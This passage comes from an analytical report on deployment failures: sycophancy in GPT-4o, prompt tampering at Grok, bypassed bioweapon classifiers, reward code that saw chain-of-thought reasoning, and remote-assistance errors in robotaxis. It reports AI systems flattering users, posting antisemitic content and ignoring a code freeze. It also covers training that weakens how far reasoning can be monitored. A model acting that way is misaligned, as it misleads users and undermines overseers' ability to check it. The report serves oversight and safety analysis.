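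Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its production servers, and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism of this plan by Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Hearn said that unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result, appeared to be missing, and he thought Anthropic was relying on evaluations instead. His criticism seems right about the sampling code, where a test could have compared the approximate method's answer with an exact one, but such a test would not have helped with the router. It would also have had to cover many batch sizes and run on the real chips, because the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

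### OpenAI's over-agreeable update, April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's servers delivered the model that the company meant to release. The fault was in the new weights, and the operational failure was the decision to release them.

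OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

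The update passed its automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was researching related problems. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update.

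The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please its users would do well in both the training and the tests. OpenAI also overruled its expert testers, whose doubts did not depend on users' approval.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, since the A/B test had already tried the model on a small group and produced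 a favourable result.

OpenAI therefore said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It had not announced this update, but promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

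A few sentences in a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour as much as retraining, and an employee can add them in minutes. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, including in replies to people who had asked about something else.

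xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and admitted that someone had circumvented it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. The repetition suggests that review was still a rule that staff could ignore, much like the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. A safety argument could rely on review only if the deployment software refused to release a prompt without a second person's approval.

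Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

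xAI blamed a separate change. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. These altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

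Elon Musk, xAI's owner, gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he described spending hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The accounts are compatible, since bad instructions may do more harm to a model already prone to follow them. But if the weights contributed, deleting old code removed only part of the hazard. xAI could have separated the causes by running the same weights with and without each set of instructions, but it published no such comparison.

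The July failure also showed a limit of the May remedy. A prompt published on GitHub shows outsiders what a company intends to give the model, but code elsewhere in the system can add to that text before the model receives it. A reviewer therefore needs a record of the complete input.

### Claude Code in 2026, and filters that did not run

Anthropic had another prolonged quality problem in March and April 2026, this time in the product around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found that Anthropic's API and serving layer were unaffected. Testing Claude through the API would therefore not have revealed the problem Claude Code's users were complaining about.

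Three changes were responsible. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users could raise the setting, but most left it alone. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, by deleting the model's older reasoning once. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long, and two unrelated experiments, one of them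 only on the company's internal systems, made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

The last change, released on 16 April, was a prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, with a tighter limit on text between actions. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

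Anthropic's 2025 plan to test its production servers continuously might not have caught these faults, because they arose in a program that ran in front of those servers. The new measures address the problem more directly. More employees will use the same build of Claude Code as the public, and every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also be rolled out gradually, with a "soak period" in which the company monitors the new version before releasing it more widely.

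A more serious gap involved safeguards that Anthropic believed were running. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors bypassed the classifiers that screen for biological-weapons content over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The traffic came from roughly 50,000 people supplying human feedback, and it skipped the classifiers because it carried an "internal use" flag, as Zvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Test results for the classifiers therefore did not apply to this traffic. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, Webull reported, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

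### A training error that weakened the evidence

An error during training can damage the evidence researchers use to monitor a model, even if the service runs normally. Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. Developers who want to keep it informative try to hide it from the reward process during training. If the reward code can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out anything that would lower its score.

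In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report accompanying the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. All of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

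The error threatened Anthropic's argument that when a model's written reasoning never mentions a subject, the model is probably not working through a long chain of steps about it, because such work depends on the text. Anthropic does not claim that the written reasoning is complete. The company said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought some effect on the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets was plausible. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the model was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words. However, that test cannot show whether the model has learned to omit incriminating thoughts.

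In the August report, as Zvi quotes it, Anthropic gave new estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one in April, possibly because the August estimates cover only episodes that the company trained on. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were gone. On Zvi's reading, the company also thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, as measured by SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a secret side task. Webull describes the 2.7% as a lower bound and says new controls aim for less than 0.1%.

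*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the repetition matters more than any one leak. An earlier, much smaller error had already exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6, and Redwood thinks it should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process. Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend heavily on readable reasoning, which limits the immediate damage. But the effect may last if developers use transcripts from these models to start training their successors.

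Redwood proposes two low-effort checks. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If the reasoning leaks to the reward code in 8% of episodes, the chance that all 100 examples look clean is about 1 in 4,000. This check is much weaker against small leaks. At a leak rate of 0.2%, a sample of 100 would miss the problem about 82% of the time, and an auditor would need around 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The second check is better suited to large numbers of episodes. A program changes only the reasoning in an episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code receives the reasoning. Redwood guessed that building a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks.

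Anthropic did catch another training error before release. While it was preparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a bug in one dataset taught the model to perform bad behaviour that it was only meant to report. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been to continue harmful text that someone else had written as if the model had said it. Correcting the data largely removed the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the dataset was used.

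### Showing that the tested system is the one in service

In a safety argument, a company could offer evidence that the system in service performs at most a stated margin worse than the evaluated one on the properties tested. The company cannot claim that the two systems are identical, because companies often edit prompts and move traffic, and different chips round numbers differently. The argument would also have to list which changes require the company to test again.

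Part of the evidence is a record of what each evaluation tested. The company can store the versions of the weights, system prompt, sampling code, compiler and filters, and the routing settings, and compare them with what handled a sample of real requests. If the record includes the full text that reached the model, this comparison could expose instructions like the ones that reappeared in Grok. It could also find traffic that skips a classifier. But it would have missed Anthropic's sampling fault, because the servers were running the code that engineers intended to run.

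To detect faults of that kind, engineers need to test behaviour on every platform through the same route that customers use, including the app. Scoring whole answers can miss these faults. Engineers can instead fix the prompt, remove the randomness from sampling and compare the tokens each server chooses with those from a trusted reference. A server that discards the most likely token will soon diverge from the reference, even if its final answer is right. To test classifiers, engineers can take a harmless message that should trigger the filter and send it through each class of traffic, including traffic marked as internal.

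The company also has to test the release as a whole, because separate approvals for each change are weak evidence about the combination. GPT-4o's training changes had each looked good alone, Claude Code's length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and Anthropic's sampling fix was harmful only because of a bug that the old workaround had hidden.

If the argument counts rollback as a mitigation, it needs evidence of the time from release to restoration. For the GPT-4o update, that was about five days, including one day for the rollback itself. Faster rollback software would have saved hours at most, while a sycophancy test before launch might have made the rollback unnecessary.

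## A remote assistant's wrong answer: Austin, January 2026

In the autumn of 2025, a software release made Waymo's cars drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo corrected the software and had updated every affected car by 17 November. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant. The assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car drove on.

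### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report that describes the sequence of events but gives no probable cause. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up pupils in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided five-lane road. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers who approach a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped.

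The Waymo, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, was coming the other way in the left eastbound lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and nobody crashed.

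Five human drivers passed the bus that morning, and the Waymo's first decision was better than any of theirs. The car moved only after the assistant replied, which suggests that the reply caused it to move. The evidence doesn't yet prove this, because Waymo's cars often resolve a question themselves before an answer arrives, and this one might have moved without the reply.

The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw. It could have been live video, a short clip or a still image. A still might have caught the strobing lights between flashes. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The question also asked two things at once, so an assistant might answer "No" because the vehicle did not look like a school bus or because its signals looked inactive. The NTSB also has not published the time between question and answer,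 the other replies the assistant could have chosen (such as "unsure"), or whether the assistant could request another view.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Star, says that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB does not make that connection or specify whether the three westbound cars passed before or after the Waymo sent its question. If Reuters is right, the same misleading cue may have reached both the car and the assistant, since traffic flowing past a bus suggests that the bus is not signalling.

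McNamara told Senator Markey that Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so investigators should be able to settle much of this. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The earlier fault, and the incidents after the fix

Waymo's explanation of the autumn fault involves a software change, not remote assistants. It appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and moved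 it to clear the road.

The first such event that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers identified the behaviour in October. From 5 to 17 November, Waymo rolled out corrected software that no longer prioritised clearing the road over waiting for a bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated.

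Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo (Topka, 2025), so some of those incidents may have had another cause or drawn no citation. The district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children usually board and leave buses. Waymo declined. The company believed its recent software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman points out that, without suspending service, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them.

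On 3 December, 40 days before the Novi assistant answered "No", NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the car or an assistant could decide to proceed. It also requested video of any assistance and an explanation of how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

The recall fix was for cars that detected a signalling bus but gave it the wrong weight. On 12 January the car did wait, so that part of the fix may have worked. But waiting depends on the car classifying the bus as signalling, and a remote assistant could change that classification. The fix was therefore evidence that Waymo's cars would stay behind stop arms only if assistants correctly answered whether a bus was signalling, or if the car could detect when they had not.

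On 14 January, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus, this one on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. Neither the NTSB's preliminary report nor the local coverage indicates whether a remote assistant took part in either incident.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency wants to establish what caused the incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle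 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents. The September event that Waymo now treats as the first of its kind drew no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin to the enforcement cameras on its buses. In Atlanta, where schools recorded six violations, reports depend on someone witnessing the violation. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

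Waymo and Koopman disagree about how this record compares with human driving. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen incidents in Austin by January, none involving a collision. It also quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Koopman cites a rough estimate that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations as people do. To check either claim, outsiders would need to know how many stopped buses the cars have encountered, a number NHTSA asked Waymo to provide for each vehicle.

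The cars' design may be part of the reason there were no collisions. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, so a car that wrongly drives on can still brake. However, a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for any vehicle to stop. Claims Journal reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a pupil was crossing the street.

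### A red light in San Francisco, January 2024

A remote assistant had misdirected a Waymo at least once before. Koopman writes that in January 2024, a Waymo ran a red light in San Francisco because a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider on the cross street, who had a green light, fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car entering the junction. Nobody reported an injury.

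In Austin the wrong answer sent a car past children boarding a bus, and in San Francisco the wrong command put a car in front of crossing traffic. Both times, the car relied on a person to interpret a traffic signal. Two known cases in two years are too few to estimate an error rate. The San Francisco case became public because a person fell off a moped, and the Austin case happened next to a bus with cameras, but wrong answers on an empty street would be recorded only in the company's logs.

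### The claim that the car can reject bad advice

The assistant's error would matter much less if the car could recognise a wrong answer, as the companies told Senator Markey. Interiano, writing for Aurora, and the representatives of the other six companies described this safeguard in different terms.

| Company | What it told the senator |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. |
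| May Mobility | The ADS must validate and approve every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it. |
| Motional | The ADS checks its surroundings at the moment of the manoeuvre and will not proceed if, for example, it detects an object in its path. |
| Nuro | The ADS overrides input that could create a safety risk. |
| Tesla | The car takes direct commands only from a standstill, within limits on speed and acceleration, after checking the connection and its own condition. |
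| Waymo | The ADS refuses unsafe path suggestions, based on real-time conditions. Waymo tests this in every software release. |
| Zoox | The robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. |

Where the companies are specific, they mostly describe checks on the car's path or its condition. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it detected a cyclist about to enter it. A check like that had little to detect in Austin, where the car could pass the bus without hitting anything. The reason to wait was the state of the bus's signals, and the car's question to the remote assistant was about those signals. Broader promises, such as Zoox's, would cover a false answer about a signal only if the car can read the signal itself.

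As an invented example, suppose assistants answer 1,000 questions about buses that are in fact signalling and get 1% of them, or 10, wrong. One wrong answer gets through if the car blocks 90% of them, but eight get through if it blocks only 20%, even though the assistants are no worse.

The car could block as few as 20% of wrong answers simply because it asks for help when its own perception is uncertain. If two out of ten wrong answers concern buses it can see clearly, it blocks both. The other eight concern buses half hidden by traffic or glare. The car asked about those because it could not classify them itself, so it has no grounds for rejecting the answers and blocks none of them.

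Waymo's real figure could be better than that pessimistic case. McNamara wrote that a car may ask for more context even when it can confidently proceed, and it then has its own assessment to compare with the reply. But the replies that change what the car does are mostly answers to questions it could not resolve while waiting, and in those cases it is least able to detect a mistake.

As the software improves, the remote assistants' answers may become harder for the car to check. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. A car can use its sensors to check a suggested path around a parked lorry. Motional did not list the other kinds of interaction. If more of them now concern the meaning of a sign or a gesture, its cars could need far fewer answers but catch a smaller share of the wrong ones.

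Waymo and Aurora also cite the car's ability to reject unsafe guidance in their answers about cybersecurity. If an honest mistake can send a car past a school bus, a deliberately false answer from someone using a stolen account might too. A company that relies on this one check against both mistakes and intruders would need to test it with false answers about signs and signals, as well as with dangerous paths.

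Waymo could also require more than one "No" before a car leaves a bus it has stopped for. The car could stay until it detects that the stop arms have folded back or the bus has driven away, or until a second assistant agrees. If each assistant independently erred 1% of the time, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 questions, but the real gain would be smaller because two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake. A car that waits behind a parked bus with nobody boarding also blocks a lane, and impatient drivers may swerve around it.

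### Advice, control and responsibility

Koopman's case against the word "advice" fits Austin closely. Koopman's test is whether the remote worker's decision can harm other road users, not whether the worker has a steering wheel. Deciding whether a bus is signalling meets that test, as does deciding whether a car can move after a crash. The NTSB found that after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that moving the car was a mistake, but the decision could have harmed someone.

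Waymo replies that the car always does the driving. McNamara wrote that the car avoids collisions in real time by itself, and that requests for assistance are not meant to help with this. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo also objects to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

Waymo's reply is accurate about who brakes and steers, but it does not answer Koopman's objection. The car on East Oltorf Street controlled its own brakes, but this did not help because the assistant's wrong answer had apparently left it with no reason to keep braking. The contrast with dispatchers also counts against Waymo, because a dispatcher knows how a flight has gone so far, while a remote assistant joins a scene partway through, looks at it for a few seconds and leaves. Koopman warns that an assistant may not have time to understand a street that is changing quickly.

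Koopman expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest staff the law allows as fleets grow, since a safety driver covers only one car while a pool of remote assistants can serve many. Koopman imagines an untrained, sleepy teenager abroad working against a timer while a chatbot says that all is well. The teenager tells a car to proceed, and it hits a pedestrian. Koopman also expects companies to eventually let a language model answer the cars' questions, because the companies themselves say the answers carry no responsibility for safety.

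As McNamara describes it, Waymo's current practice is very different from this. Assistants must pass a test for each type of question before they answer live ones, and they retrain every six months. Every three months, 45% of them take a random drug and alcohol test. The company sets these rules itself, and Koopman predicts that cost pressure will weaken such rules. The Austin case shows that an assistant can give a wrong answer under the present rules, but not whether those rules will weaken.

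How a company responds to such a mistake affects whether it can learn from it. Waymo told the senator that it immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining before the assistant returns to live work. That makes sense if the assistant was careless, but if the picture was poor or the question confusing, the next assistant will face the same problem. Waymo also scores assistants on both handling time and correctness, so they may have a reason to answer quickly when a second look would be better. Aurora says it investigates how an error occurred and, where appropriate, changes the tools or the process.

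Koopman proposes holding the manufacturer responsible. One practical advantage is that the manufacturer, unlike the assistant, can redesign the question and picture the assistant receives and how the car responds to a doubtful reply.

### Staff in the Philippines and American driving licences

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey focused on who the assistants are and where they work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use staff overseas. Those workers need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The senator's office argues that road rules differ between countries, that remote centres abroad may fall under foreign law instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection, and that distance slows the data link. It wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

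The office uses the Austin incident to support its case, and asks whether the assistant had an American licence. The assistant almost certainly did, because they were in Michigan and Waymo requires all its assistants to have a licence. Overseas staffing cannot explain this wrong answer. Someone with an American licence once learned to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, but may still be unable to tell from a car's camera whether the lights are flashing.

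One mistake in Michigan is also weak evidence in favour of the overseas centres. Suppose, for illustration, that American and Philippine staff answer equal numbers of questions and the Philippine staff err three times as often. A quarter of the wrong answers would still come from the United States, so it would be no surprise if the first one to become public did. A fair comparison would require Waymo to publish each centre's error rates for the same kinds of question, because it reserves the most complex tasks for American staff and a simple average would mislead.

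Koopman also wants assistants to hold licences, but mainly so that they can be held legally accountable. Koopman recommends that states require remote workers to be in a specified place, such as the state where the cars run, and that companies keep logs of who took part in each interaction. Under such a rule, even a worker in Michigan might be too far away to assist cars in Texas. A nearby worker is easier to question after a crash, but no more likely to have read the bus's signals correctly.

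### How often assistants are wrong

Waymo scores its assistants' answers for correctness, so it must have some idea of their error rate, but it has not published the figure. It also withheld the incidents in which assistance had contributed to a crash or near miss, calling them confidential business information. Of the seven companies, only Motional told the senator outright that it had had no such incidents. The number of requests matters in judging the service, because at any fixed error rate twice as many answers mean twice as many mistakes, though Waymo argues that the raw number is not material to judging the ADS.

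A company could check its assistants' answers about school buses against footage from the buses' own cameras, which record whether the stop arms were out. If 3,000 answers in a row were correct, it could say with 95% confidence that the error rate for such questions was below about one in 1,000. Answers about empty roads or parked vans should not count towards the 3,000, because they would hide a weakness in reading signals.

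Measuring how often the car blocks a wrong answer is harder, because wrong answers are rare. In the invented example, 1,000 questions produced only ten. Even if the car blocked nine, its true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Engineers can get more cases by replaying recorded scenes in simulation, giving the car the wrong answer each time and counting how often it drives off. They need to use scenes in which a car asked for help and was still unsure when the answer came, because scenes the car understood would make the check look stronger than it was on East Oltorf Street.

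## Remote drivers who crashed: Tesla, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's assistant in Michigan could only answer a query from the car, but Tesla's remote staff can also take the controls. By November 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five cases in which a robotaxi hit something while a remote worker was driving or guiding it.

### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025, shortly after Tesla opened its service there with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. A car had stopped on a street and its automated driving system would not move it forward, so the monitor asked the remote team for help. According to Tesla's narrative, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026), a remote driver took control, gradually sped up, steered towards the left side of the street and went "up the curb and made contact with a metal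 fence". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* gives the speed as 8 mph.

In January 2026 another Austin monitor asked for help with navigation. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), which reproduces Tesla's filing, a remote driver took over while the car was stopped and drove straight on. The car scraped its front-left wing and tyre against a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. It was dark in Austin, whether the filing's time of 03:44 is local or universal.

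In the third crash, in Houston in May 2026, a car needed help to leave a dead-end residential road. It went onto a grassy slope and, as the remote worker continued to recover it, hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely", so it is unclear whether the worker was steering or sending instructions. But Tesla entered the operator type as remote, which Electrek found the company had never done before.

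These crashes hurt one person, the safety monitor in the fence crash. Tesla reported only property damage in the other two. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital. Electrek lists this crash as the only one in the filings released in May with an injury that did not need hospital treatment. Accounts differ on where the monitors sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places them behind the wheel, where they could have braked, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* places them in the passenger seat. The January filing records only that a monitor was present.

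Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found two more cases in filings that NHTSA released in the autumn. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, read the narratives of all five crashes. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote driver took over, and the fifth gives no reason for the takeover.

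Motorhead also found no crash with a remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is expected, since both companies say their staff do not drive remotely. A crash that followed a wrong answer from remote staff would be recorded as one with the ADS driving, so the finding does not show that their remote staff cause fewer crashes.

### Crash reports without narratives

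Outsiders learned only in May 2026 that remote drivers had been at the controls in the first two crashes. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and each report includes a short narrative. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only company testing or running such vehicles that withheld every narrative as confidential business information. Tesla argued that publishing them would harm it financially. In May it released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported up to then. The updated January filing has a March submission date, so Tesla may have sent NHTSA the public version some weeks before anyone else could read it.

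Until then, analysts had only the date, place, speed and a few coded fields. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, published in January, lists what is evidently the fence crash as "Hit fixed object, causing minor injury". Most readers would have taken that for a software mistake, and the coded fields also suggested one. For the January crash, Tesla had reported the ADS as "verified engaged" and the operator type as "None", although a person was driving.

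The missing narratives also affected estimates of how safe the cars were. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got about one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average American driver. Fortune's rate counts every crash equally, whatever its cause. When the narratives came out, Electrek concluded that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes by running into the back or side of the Tesla. The crash count had therefore made the driving software look worse than it was, partly because of other motorists and partly because of Tesla's remote drivers. Without the narratives, anyone assessing remote driving could not tell which crashes involved it.

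In February 2026, Senator Markey asked Tesla to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, including cases where the remote worker overrode the car. When Tesla replied on 26 March, one remote driver had already hit the fence and another had hit the barricade. The company disclosed that its staff could drive the cars, but it did not answer the question about crashes and near misses, or those about delay and how often staff step in. It said that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets.

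A company can therefore file every crash report on time without revealing the hazard. Even after May, the coded fields are not a reliable way to find crashes involving remote operators. Motorhead found that two of the five reports do not mark a remote operator in the relevant field, so a researcher who filtered by that field would miss them.

### The delay between seeing and steering

When a person drives a car remotely, the car's cameras record the street, and its computer compresses the video and sends it to the driver over a mobile network. The driver watches a screen, decides what to do and moves the controls. The command travels back to the car, which checks it, and the steering, motor or brakes respond. The driver can see the result only after the car has compressed and sent new video.

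Each step adds delay, so the driver sees the street as it was a moment ago, and the car responds to the steering after a further delay. The usual error is overcorrection. The driver turns the wheel, sees no change, turns it further, and then finds the car has turned too far.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected delay figures from the seven companies, though for remote assistance rather than remote driving. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds one way and a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and Zoox a worst case of 333. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 in the other direction. Tesla, the only company that lets its remote staff drive, gave no figure.

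One-way figures understate the delay for a remote driver, because video has to reach the driver and the driver's command has to travel back to the car. On Motional's link, the round trip would be 380 milliseconds, not counting the time the driver takes to react or the car takes to respond.

The senator's office based its warning about 300-millisecond delays in remote driving on *Teleoperation* (2019), a paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Tesla has not said whether the delay on its own link stays below that figure.

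Driving simulators are good for studying how delay affects a driver, because researchers can change the delay while keeping the road, traffic and picture constant, and crashes harm nobody. They are much less useful for estimating how often Tesla's staff will hit something. Participants in an experiment know they are about to drive, whereas a remote worker may have been waiting for a request. Simulators also leave out dirty lenses, glare and dropped video frames unless researchers add them. But Tesla's staff have training and a speed limit that volunteers in a general experiment would not have. These differences push the error rate in opposite directions, so we can't assume it is higher or lower in real operations than in a simulator.

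A delay threshold also depends on speed. During a 300-millisecond network delay, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. If the driver then needs one second to react and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the total stopping distance from when the obstacle enters the camera's view is about 7.8 metres at 10 mph and 35 metres at 30 mph. The network delay accounts for about a sixth of the distance at 10 mph.

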